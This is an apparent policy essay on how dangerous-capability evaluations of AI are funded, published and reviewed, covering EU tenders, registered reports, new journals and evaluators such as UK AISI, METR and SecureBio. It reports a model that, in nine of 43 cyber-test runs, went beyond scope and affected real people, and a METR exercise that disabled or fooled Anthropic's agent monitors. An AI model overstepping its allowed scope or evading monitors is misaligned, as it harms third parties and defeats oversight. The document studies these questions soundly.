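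The European Commission pays for evaluation work that its contractors mostly can't publish. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires contractors to build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", adapt existing public tests and carry out uplift studies on request. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the tender's total value, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here* lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of control over AI.

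*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names the winners of the first of these contracts. FAR.AI, a non-profit, leads the group. SecureBio and SaferAI are its partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp are subcontractors. None of the six is a university. We would expect this if academics avoid work they can't publish, but universities may also have lacked the staff to bid, or may have bid and lost.

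The sums are modest. If the contract pays its full €1.8 million over three years, each of the six organisations will get an average of €100,000 a year, roughly enough for one specialist. The whole cyber budget would buy little more than 40 unpublished flaws at the lowest price Canal quoted.

Much of the charitable money comes from one funder. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 count, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, while the next most frequent charitable funder appears in ten. In 2026 the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals to test whether AI could help experts work on new and dangerous pathogens. According to its *Request for Proposals* page, the call closed in May and the organisation wasn't sure when it would open another. A research group can't easily keep virologists on staff between calls, and academic credit for maintaining tests would not pay their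 wages.

A shortage of qualified groups may also limit these evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. Its members decide who gets access to their models, so they have some influence over how many such organisations exist.

### Biology against cybersecurity

Comparing cybersecurity with biology gives a rough test of whether openness rules shape what academics build. Hacking tests can usually be public, but the most relevant biology tests often can't. If the rules have an effect, public hacking tests should be more common at academic conferences than hazardous biology tests.

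The accepted papers are some evidence for this. Three of the five well-known ones are about hacking, and WMDP, the only one with biology questions, leaves out the most sensitive ones. The 2026 count found only three papers on biological risk, but the 55 it lists under dangerous capabilities aren't divided by domain and could include more. It also has no separate category for cybersecurity, so it can't be used to calculate the ratio of biology to cybersecurity papers.

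A second catalogue, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also has no heading for cyberattacks. It lists 13 papers on autonomy, six on weapons of mass destruction and three on self-replication. Its introductory post, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, explains that the review leaves out most work on misuse. Six is therefore probably an undercount of the weapons papers, and cyber tests may be missing for the same reason.

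Demand doesn't seem to explain why there are more cyber tests than biology tests. The European Commission set aside almost as much money for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as for cyberattacks. The Commission is only one buyer, and its budget reflects expected costs as well as need, but nothing in it suggests that governments want many more cyber tests. More likely, something makes biology tests harder to produce or publish.

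Secrecy is one of several possible limits on these evaluations. A computer science student can build a hacking benchmark without outside help, but a virology test needs specialists who rarely attend machine-learning conferences, and a laboratory trial needs physical facilities. Machine-learning researchers would probably still build more cyber tests than biology tests even if every conference accepted secret data.

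Most tasks in autonomy tests, such as training a small model or repairing software, would be safe to publish, so secrecy hardly explains why non-profits rather than universities have led much of this work. The reason may be that long tasks and human baselines are expensive. If so, cost could also be limiting university work on biology tests.

A better comparison would keep the subject and the cost the same and change only the hazard. Researchers could follow university teams that work with virologists and see whether those asking harmless questions finish and publish more often than those asking dangerous ones. NeurIPS could also check whether submissions with private data fell after it tightened its rules in 2025 and 2026. Its records would not include anyone who read the rules and never started, so someone would have to ask virologists and security researchers which tests they had considered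 building and why they gave up.

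## Would registered reports or new journals reward this work better?

A team that spends 18 months on a careful evaluation usually finds out only at the end whether anyone will publish it. Journals in psychology and several other fields address this with registered reports. Before anyone collects data, reviewers judge the study's plan and the journal commits to publishing the results. Other venues have changed how they handle finished papers, for instance by no longer requiring novelty or by paying reviewers.

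### How a registered report works

Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, describe two rounds of review. At Stage 1, researchers submit their research question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, along with any pilot data. Reviewers can ask for changes before the study is carried out. If the plan passes, the journal gives it "in principle acceptance", a promise to publish the study whatever the results. The researchers then usually archive the approved plan, either publicly or under a temporary embargo, before carrying out the study.

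At Stage 2, the authors add their results and conclusions. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. They can't reconsider whether the study was worth doing, and editors can't reject the paper because the results are dull. Even a design flaw that everyone missed at Stage 1 normally leads only to a paragraph on limitations. The authors can add analyses they thought of later, provided they label them. A journal can reject a badly executed study only if it failed quality checks set out in the plan.

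Two journals launched registered reports in their present form in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that more than 300 journals now offer them. Most are in psychology, neuroscience and the social sciences. However, *Nature Communications* opened the format to every field in 2022 (*Expanding registered reports*, 2022), so researchers can already submit a biosecurity trial there. Laboratory biologists have also used the format. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, reviewers at *eLife* approved the plans for a large set of cancer replications before the experiments began.

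Authors seem to have a good chance of getting a registered report accepted. *Misaligned incentives in mental health research* reports that *Cortex*, one of the first journals to offer the format, rejected 10% of registered reports at Stage 1 and none at Stage 2, compared with about 90% of ordinary papers. The format also seems open to junior researchers. Chambers and Tzavella found that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers led 78% of the registered reports submitted to *Cortex*, compared with 67% of a sample of ordinary articles.

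An early decision would help evaluators even if the acceptance rate stayed the same. Take the two illustrative projects from the earlier calculation of academic credit, a public benchmark that takes 6 months and a careful evaluation that takes 18, each with a 25.3% chance of acceptance. Under ordinary review, a team that dropped every rejected paper would spend 18 ÷ 0.253, or 71, months of work for each evaluation it published, compared with 24 for a benchmark. Now suppose that writing a plan takes the first 2 of the 18 months, and that reviewers reject plans as often as they rejected papers. The team would write about three failed plans for each successful one, at a total cost of

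18 + (2 × 2.95) = 24 months

The careful evaluation would then take no more work than the benchmark. Real teams resubmit rejected papers, which weakens the effect. If every project gets three attempts, the careful evaluation takes 1.9 times as much work as the benchmark, down from three times under ordinary review. These figures count months of work and exclude time spent waiting for decisions.

### Evidence from psychology

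In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) tested whether registered reports reduce the bias towards positive results. They compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A gap this large is hard to explain without some bias in the ordinary literature, but the format may not account for all of it. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who are sure of publication may test riskier ideas, and that researchers who choose registered reports may already be unusually careful.

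For dangerous capability evaluations, a "positive" result is usually an alarming one. An academic may find it easier to publish evidence that a chatbot helps novices do something dangerous than evidence that it doesn't, while the chatbot's developer might prefer the opposite result. In-principle acceptance, given before the results are known, protects against both preferences, and a public plan makes it obvious if a promised result never appears. But acceptance can't help if the developer refuses access or has a contractual right to block publication.

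In a second study, on research quality, Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to compare 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. The Center for Open Science described the study in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half were on similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind, judged the question and methods before seeing the results, and rated the papers on 19 criteria in all. The team partly concealed which papers were registered reports.

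The registered reports had higher average scores than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. The difference was substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but slight for novelty, where the data were also compatible with a small advantage for ordinary papers. Nobody assigned studies to a format at random, so better projects may have ended up as registered reports. The evidence is encouraging, but much of it comes from people who already believed in the idea. The Center for Open Science promotes the format, and Chambers edits registered reports at several journals.

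### Why machine learning has barely used it

Machine-learning researchers have tried a version of registered reports. In 2019, a workshop at ICCV, a computer vision conference, reviewed proposals for experiments before researchers ran them, and workshops at NeurIPS did the same in 2020 and 2021. Authors presented their accepted proposals, and those at the NeurIPS workshops could then run the experiments and publish the results, including failures, in the workshop's proceedings. None of the large machine-learning conferences seems to have made this a regular part of its main programme.

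The most likely reason is that many machine-learning experiments are quick. A researcher who can test an idea overnight has little reason to wait months for approval, and will probably revise the idea several times before writing anything down. A rival may also publish first during the wait. Finally, a workshop paper helps a career less than a main-conference paper, so participants accepted extra constraints for a smaller reward.

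These objections are much weaker for an uplift study. A team that has hired a laboratory and recruited 150 volunteers can't rerun the experiment the next night, and a rival is unlikely to be running the same study. The trial also tests a specific hypothesis, which the format was designed for. Expert red-teaming is a much worse fit, because the specialists choose what to try next based on the model's latest responses.

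### What a real trial gained from registering its plan

Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial on a public website before participants began work. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial had started but before they knew who had been in which group. This was preregistration rather than a registered report, because no journal had reviewed the plan or promised to publish the result.

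The study's main outcome was the share of novices who completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, and AI made no clear difference to it. Other results looked better for AI. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025).

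Hong and colleagues had committed in advance to the core sequence, so they led with the null result and reported cell culture as a secondary finding. A team free to choose its headline after seeing the results could have announced that AI significantly improves novices' laboratory skills. In the same month, Zhang and colleagues reported large gains on computer-based tasks. If only positive results were published, the literature would include their study but not the laboratory trial.

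The plan still had to change. On the second day, the researchers added an easier standard for moving on from the opening test, which involved measuring small volumes of liquid, because so few participants had passed it. They also lowered the amount of DNA required in one task before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial, but before they knew which participants were in which group, they cut the amount of harmless virus required for success to a fifth of the original. The blinding meant that they couldn't have chosen these changes to favour one group.

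Under a registered report, such changes have to be minor and need an editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. An editor who took a week to reply would have held up 153 paid participants. A sensible plan would therefore specify what happens if nearly everyone fails the first task, and pilot testing would help identify such problems.

### What earlier review could have added

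The trial's main weakness was its size, which reviewers can only do something about beforehand. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

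where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The table applies it to three sets of rates.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's own plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| A survey of specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 115 |
| The observed internet rate, doubled by AI | 6.6% | 13.2% | 347 |

The first row is close to the 75 or so per group that the researchers aimed for. In the last row, a trial able to detect a doubling from the true starting rate would have needed nearly 700 people, about four and a half times as many as took part. A Stage 1 reviewer could have asked for a larger trial, an easier main outcome or a longer pilot. But the researchers had already consulted experts and run pilot tests, and the forecasters were too optimistic as well, so reviewers might have approved the same design.

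Reviewers could also have questioned how well the participants would use the AI. Everyone had four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI often scored lower than the AI did on its own. A reviewer worried about more skilled attackers might have asked for better training, which nobody can add once the trial is over.

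Researchers can follow a fixed plan and still misinterpret a measurement. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for a DNA assembly task and only 12 completed it, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and later used those, and only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original coding implied.

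This matters for interpreting the trial because it attributes some of the failure to the models' advice rather than the novices' manual skill, and the advice is likely to improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found the problem through an unplanned analysis of detailed records. A registered report allows such analyses, but this one depended on access to the notebooks and transcripts.

### A timetable against new models

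Chambers and Tzavella say that Stage 1 review typically adds several months before research can begin. The delay can be longer for research that needs ethical approval, because the journal and the ethics committee may each demand changes to a plan that the other has already approved. The timetable below is for a trial like Hong and colleagues'. The trial lasts as long as theirs did, and the analysis takes six months, which is the time between their last session and the date on their paper. The other durations are assumptions.

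| Step | Length | Months since submission of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 review | 4 months | 4 |
| Ethics approval and recruitment | 2 months | 6 |
| Trial | 2 months | 8 |
| Analysis and writing | 6 months | 14 |
| Stage 2 review | 2 months | 16 |

If the plan names particular models at submission, those models will be at least 16 months old when the paper appears. If it instead gives a rule, such as "the strongest models on sale when the trial begins", they will be about 10 months old. With such a rule, a registered report delays the answer by four months, but its models are no older at publication than those in an ordinary paper with a two-month review, because the Stage 1 delay comes before the trial. Posting the results online before Stage 2 review can save another two months.

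New models also arrive during a trial. Hong and colleagues' participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before it ended. Their results describe a mixture of models, most of them from the start of the summer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered the participants, so the trial's estimate of AI's effect was out of date within about 15 months. The figures for the internet group should stay accurate for longer and would help anyone planning the next trial.

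A registered report could not have settled whether to release a model that outside evaluators had for only a week or two. But a plan that reviewers had already approved might help, because a team could start as soon as it got access. PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews plans independently of any journal, shortens the wait for review by booking reviewers for a fixed date while a team is still writing its plan ("scheduled review"). It also lets one approved plan lead to several papers ("programmatic" reports).

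The second option could suit the work that earns the least academic credit, which is repeating the same test on new models. Reviewers would approve the method once, and the team could then publish each round of results, whether or not they were surprising. The team would have to specify in its plan when the test has become too easy to be worth repeating. A hiring committee also might not give much credit for the fourth paper in such a series.

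Teams that can't wait for Stage 1 can use results-blind review, in which they finish the study and then show reviewers everything except the results. Chambers and Tzavella counted at least 13 journals that offered this. It removes the delay and still stops reviewers from favouring exciting findings. However, reviewers can no longer improve the design, and the team may already have picked the analysis that gave the answer they liked.

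### Promising to publish something dangerous

Registered reports don't solve the problem of secret test items. A Stage 1 plan can explain how a team will recruit virologists and check their answers, but the questions usually don't exist yet. Reviewers still need to see the questions at Stage 2 to judge their quality, so someone has to find reviewers who can be trusted with them. Journals with registered reports generally expect authors to share data and materials as far as ethics and the law permit, which leaves more room to argue for withholding the questions than the data-release rules at NeurIPS do.

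In-principle acceptance also creates a new difficulty, because the journal promises to publish results before seeing them, and they may turn out to be hazardous. If a trial found an unexpectedly easy way for novices to complete a dangerous procedure, the authors and the journal would have good reason to break a promise that was meant to hold whatever the results.

The obvious answer would be to write a safety exception into the plan and have an independent panel decide when it applies. Hong and colleagues had a similar panel of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who advised on the design, considered the risks of publication and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, one of them an industry body for AI developers, each had a representative on the panel. A journal should probably exclude sponsors from such a decision, since they could otherwise use the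 safety exception as a respectable excuse to suppress an embarrassing result.

### Journals that don't require novelty

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions of finished papers all year round. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper doesn't need a new method or a record score. An academic who ran an established hacking benchmark on a new model and described the result accurately could meet both criteria. If the benchmark were private, reviewers would still have trouble checking the evidence.

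The idea is spreading to neighbouring subjects. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which also concentrates on technical correctness, began accepting papers throughout the year in October. One reason it gives is that, with a single deadline, reviewers are chosen for their availability as much as their expertise. Rolling submissions would help biosecurity papers, because an editor could take an extra month to find a virologist.

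NeurIPS's new reproducibility track takes only papers that TMLR has already accepted, and a committee then checks briefly that they suit the track. The papers count as TMLR publications and don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes papers that confirm a result as well as those that fail to reproduce it, and recommends sharing code without requiring it. The track is run by the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an exercise in reproducing published results. Its organizers acknowledge that such work earns little reward in a field that usually judges papers by their novelty, and they have spent eight years adding incentives, from journal publication to a place at the conference.

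The track could reward someone for stress-testing a dangerous capability benchmark, but it covers only claims published at leading machine-learning venues since 2025. Cybench, CVE-Bench and RE-Bench qualify, but WMDP and NYU CTF Bench came out a year too early. Decisions about safeguards depend on the scores in developers' system cards, but a system card isn't a conference or journal paper, so an attempt to reproduce one of those scores would seem to fall outside the scope too.

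Judging by their titles, none of the 16 papers the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists for this year is about dangerous capabilities. The closest is a study of how reliably AI agents use websites. Two papers re-examine the same interpretability work, and two others re-examine the same method for making recommendations fairer. Past editions drew many entries from university courses, where students need a result they can reproduce with few resources within a term. With so few papers in the track's first year, it is too early to say whether evaluators of dangerous capabilities will use it.

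### The Unjournal

The Unjournal commissions experts to evaluate and rate research that is already public, but doesn't publish papers itself, so it can assess work that no conference has accepted. This could suit system cards and trials that appear only online. The AI-related work it has evaluated includes a survey on safety practices at AI companies and a forecasting tournament on human extinction.

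The Unjournal's plans for this field are unsettled. Its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a discussion page from April, says the group had followed the subject for more than a year without committing to a clear strategy. The page also raises the question of whether the group should move into technical AI safety.

Reviews can come too late even without a publication queue. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used companies' charts to argue that one way of improving language models was very inefficient. Six months later The Unjournal was still considering whether to check Ord's calculations, and conceded that the time for a rapid response had passed. System cards would pose the same problem, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time a six-month review is finished.

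### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is a new venue for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Charitable funds pay for it, and its advisers include Paul Christiano, who started the evaluation project that became METR. It opened to all authors on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*).

Its scope rules out most dangerous capability evaluations. The editors reject benchmark and dataset papers without review, along with capability evaluations that lack "an accompanying theoretical or conceptual advance". A paper's main claim must remain significant if one removes any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. The finding that a certain chatbot didn't help 77 novices in a laboratory would fail that test, but a general argument about why question sets overestimate practical help might pass.

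The Alignment Journal wants more negative results, but its examples are mostly theoretical, such as proofs that something is impossible. It also welcomes refutations of published results. Its scope doesn't mention routine replications, and a rerun that confirmed an earlier score would have little chance of acceptance. The four papers its website lists as under review fit this pattern. Three develop mathematical results about AI agents, and the fourth reviews the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

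Evaluators could still borrow the Alignment Journal's review system. In early plans, the journal proposed paying each reviewer between about $500 and $2,000. Under one possible scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review could earn $1,500 if it arrived even sooner and the reviewer wrote a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. If a test is partly secret, outsiders could learn from such a summary what vetted reviewers thought of the secret questions.

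The planned budget was about $3,000 per paper. At 15 minutes per question, a virologist would need about 80 hours to check the answers to all 322 questions in VCT, so $3,000 would pay for one full check at around $37 an hour. A funder could afford that, and it is far more scrutiny than a volunteer reviewer can give. But many government employees can't accept the money, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute, who are some of the best-qualified reviewers.

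### Which format suits which evaluation

The entries below are judgements based on each venue's stated rules, since few evaluators of dangerous capabilities have yet tried them.

| Format | Laboratory trial with a null result | Old test on a new model | Mostly secret question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered report | Good fit | Possible under a long-term plan | Depends on finding vetted reviewers |
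| TMLR | Good fit | Possible | Hard for reviewers to verify |
| NeurIPS reproducibility track | Only if it re-tests a recent published claim | Only for recent published tests | Hard for reviewers to verify |
| The Unjournal | Could evaluate it, but not publish it | Could evaluate it, but probably late | No settled policy |
| Alignment Journal | Only with a conceptual advance | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

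Researchers need money for a laboratory as well as a promise of publication, and some funders and journals have tried to provide both at once. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes partnerships in which a team submits one proposal and the funder and the journal consider it at the same time. This would suit uplift studies well, because they are expensive and a funder has as much interest as a journal in finding out beforehand that a trial is too small. The grant would still end with the trial, and repeating the trial on the next generation of models would require a new grant.

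## Can institutional evaluators do what academic credit does not?

A university group that wants to repeat a laboratory trial on newer models needs another grant and usually has to argue that the work is new. Institutional evaluators are government bodies, non-profits or companies that employ people to test AI systems. They can tell their staff to run the trial again, and can pay them to correct an answer key or spend a year on questions that nobody outside the organization will read.

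A flat salary removes the reward that, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pulls effort away from careful checking, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to check well. Evaluators also need access from developers and renewed funding. Most of the evidence on how they handle these pressures dates from 2026, so it covers only a few cases.

### Research science and regulatory science

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about scientific advisers to American regulators, Sheila Jasanoff distinguishes research science from regulatory science. Researchers look for original and significant findings, publish them as papers, answer mainly to their peers and can take as long as the problem needs. Regulatory science is meant to help someone make a decision. Government and industry staff do most of it, often to a legal deadline, and much of it never appears in a journal. They answer to courts, legislators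 and the press as well as to other scientists.

Many of the tasks that earn little credit at a conference are routine in regulatory science. Toxicologists run the same approved protocol on one chemical after another, and no one expects the protocol to be novel. Checking the answer key of VCT, the virology question set, would be a normal assignment there too, even if the check found no errors.

Jasanoff's book also warns against expecting too much from official science. In 1985, a panel of outside scientists told the US Environmental Protection Agency that its data were too weak to support action against Alar, a chemical growers sprayed on apples. The agency backed down, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from food crops only in 1989, after further studies and a public outcry. Scientists can reasonably ask for better data, but a regulator who waits for it is deciding to leave the chemical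 in use in the meantime.

Jasanoff argued that experts and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins. Anthropic and OpenAI's different thresholds for VCT are an example. Both companies start from measured human scores, but measurement cannot determine how skilled a virologist a chatbot has to match before its ability is worrying.

### Two government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 the institute reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. At that rate, the European Commission's €9.08 million tender for evaluation work would fund the institute for about six weeks. Developers give it access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

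The institute publishes research papers, analyses of trends and Inspect, a free software package for running evaluations. It has been more guarded about individual models. When it published its first results in 2024, it used colours in place of the names of the five models it had tested. Readers could see how capable the models were as a group but could not compare the scores with a particular company's own claims.

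Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a routine test that year in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report on 4 August, even though its own settings had made the incident possible. It has since changed its practice on internet access.

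Salaried staff have an advantage because they can repeat a test. If each run had the same 9-in-43 chance of going wrong, a team that could pay for only five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. Anthropic published its own analysis in October alongside an independent report on the institute's website, so outsiders could compare two accounts of the same behaviour.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and later that year it published joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart. In 2025 it published an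 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose permission it didn't need because anyone could download the models.

### Two non-profits

METR, which built the RE-Bench test of AI research skill, focuses on whether AI systems could escape human control or speed up AI development. Its June progress report (METR, 2026) describes sending a researcher to work inside Anthropic for weeks and test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not check the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find the same trick very hard.

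An outside academic couldn't have run that test. METR also tests models before release and reviews companies' own risk assessments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted a removal.

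SecureBio, which helped create VCT, has published its rules for assessing the biological capabilities of unreleased models. It asks for a version of the model without safety training or filters, and reports which versions it received and how long it had access to them. Some developers pay the costs of an assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result, and SecureBio discloses the payment.

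Several of SecureBio's rules would be hard for an academic to follow while also publishing at NeurIPS. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the questions it shares. For its other private tests, it withholds the answers from developers and gives them only summary scores, so they can't tell which questions a model got wrong and train it on those. It also plants "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that make leaks easier to detect.

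The developer reads SecureBio's report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but it has no right to remove a bad result. SecureBio itself decides what is too hazardous to publish, based either on an established list of topics that models should refuse to discuss or on advice from academics, civil society and governments. If SecureBio cuts something, it tells readers whether the cut materially affects the conclusions.

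### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR's recent work for Anthropic shows how this kind of expert review differs from a conference's. A section of more than 60 pages in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment that did occur.

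Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material that the public can't see. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after reading the company's comments.

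Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

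A conference reviewer with only the public text would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. But readers of METR's review can't examine the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's reading of them. They also have to trust Anthropic, because METR relied on the company's account and didn't run new tests for the review. If Anthropic's staff overlooked or understated a problem, METR had limited means of finding out.

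Earlier reviews give some reason to trust METR's judgement. In February, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR received an unredacted copy, asked more than two dozen questions and checked the redactions against four criteria. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's case that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and it objected to the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

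METR's public review of Anthropic's report was better than the reviews most benchmark papers get. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR wrote a second review of the expected changes, published both and told readers to rely on the first. Journals seldom let outsiders see how a paper changed in response to criticism.

### More access, fewer published reasons

From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR much wider access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had stronger evidence than the October review, but outsiders could check less of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms in detail.

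| | Misalignment review (October) | Research speed-up assessment (November) |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private risk report, scores of unreleased models, internal training metrics, and interviews with researchers |
| What Anthropic could remove | Anything, including the whole review | Non-public information |
| What Anthropic did remove | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

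METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and it was not given the chance. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers whether a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

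Outsiders can follow part of the calculation, which uses a combined score from many benchmarks. That score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these fitted the data about equally well. The judgement that the ratio is near 2 therefore depends partly on evidence that readers can't see.

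The private material also showed that one of Anthropic's public statements was misleading. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company wrote in the private version that it had plausibly passed 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. "Roughly 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

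Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason has some merit, particularly for anyone who already thinks AI development is too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody outside the two organisations can tell how much of the missing evidence needed to be removed. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

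### STREAM and the reporting of private tests

Evaluators can keep a test private and still describe it well. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for doing this when developers report chemical and biological benchmarks in system cards. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test relates to, how its makers wrote and graded the questions, and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance. They should also give the scores, compare them with a human or other baseline, and explain how the results affected their view of the risk.

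*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. All three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact test conditions.

Those two gaps are also where STREAM is most likely to conflict with secrecy. STREAM sets rules for the report and doesn't require a developer to publish the whole test, so the developer could show readers the format with a harmless sample question and keep the dangerous questions private. The testing conditions are harder to disclose safely. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried, since a model may fail only because they used a poor method. But a clever method for drawing out a dangerous skill can be an information hazard, as Shevlane and colleagues warned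 in 2023.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure. The public gets the main findings, the results of public benchmarks and the study's limitations. A trusted network also gets the full threat model, the detailed methods and a closer analysis of the results. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model's safeguards go only to a few recipients. The tier can change if a test turns up something unexpectedly dangerous.

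A full threat model can resemble a plan of attack, so restricting it is sensible. "Detailed methods" is much broader. It could include the number of attempts a model had at each question, which is no use to an attacker but matters a lot to anyone interpreting the score. The forum represents AI developers, who have other reasons to prefer a small readership, and STREAM is the better default for details like this.

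Government institutes are writing similar advice. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its data, scoring and procedure. The document is part of a series with contributions from the EU, France and Singapore. None of this guidance lets a reader check whether an answer key is right. A developer could fill in every line of STREAM's template for a private test whose answer key has 20 errors.

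### Can evaluators afford to criticise developers?

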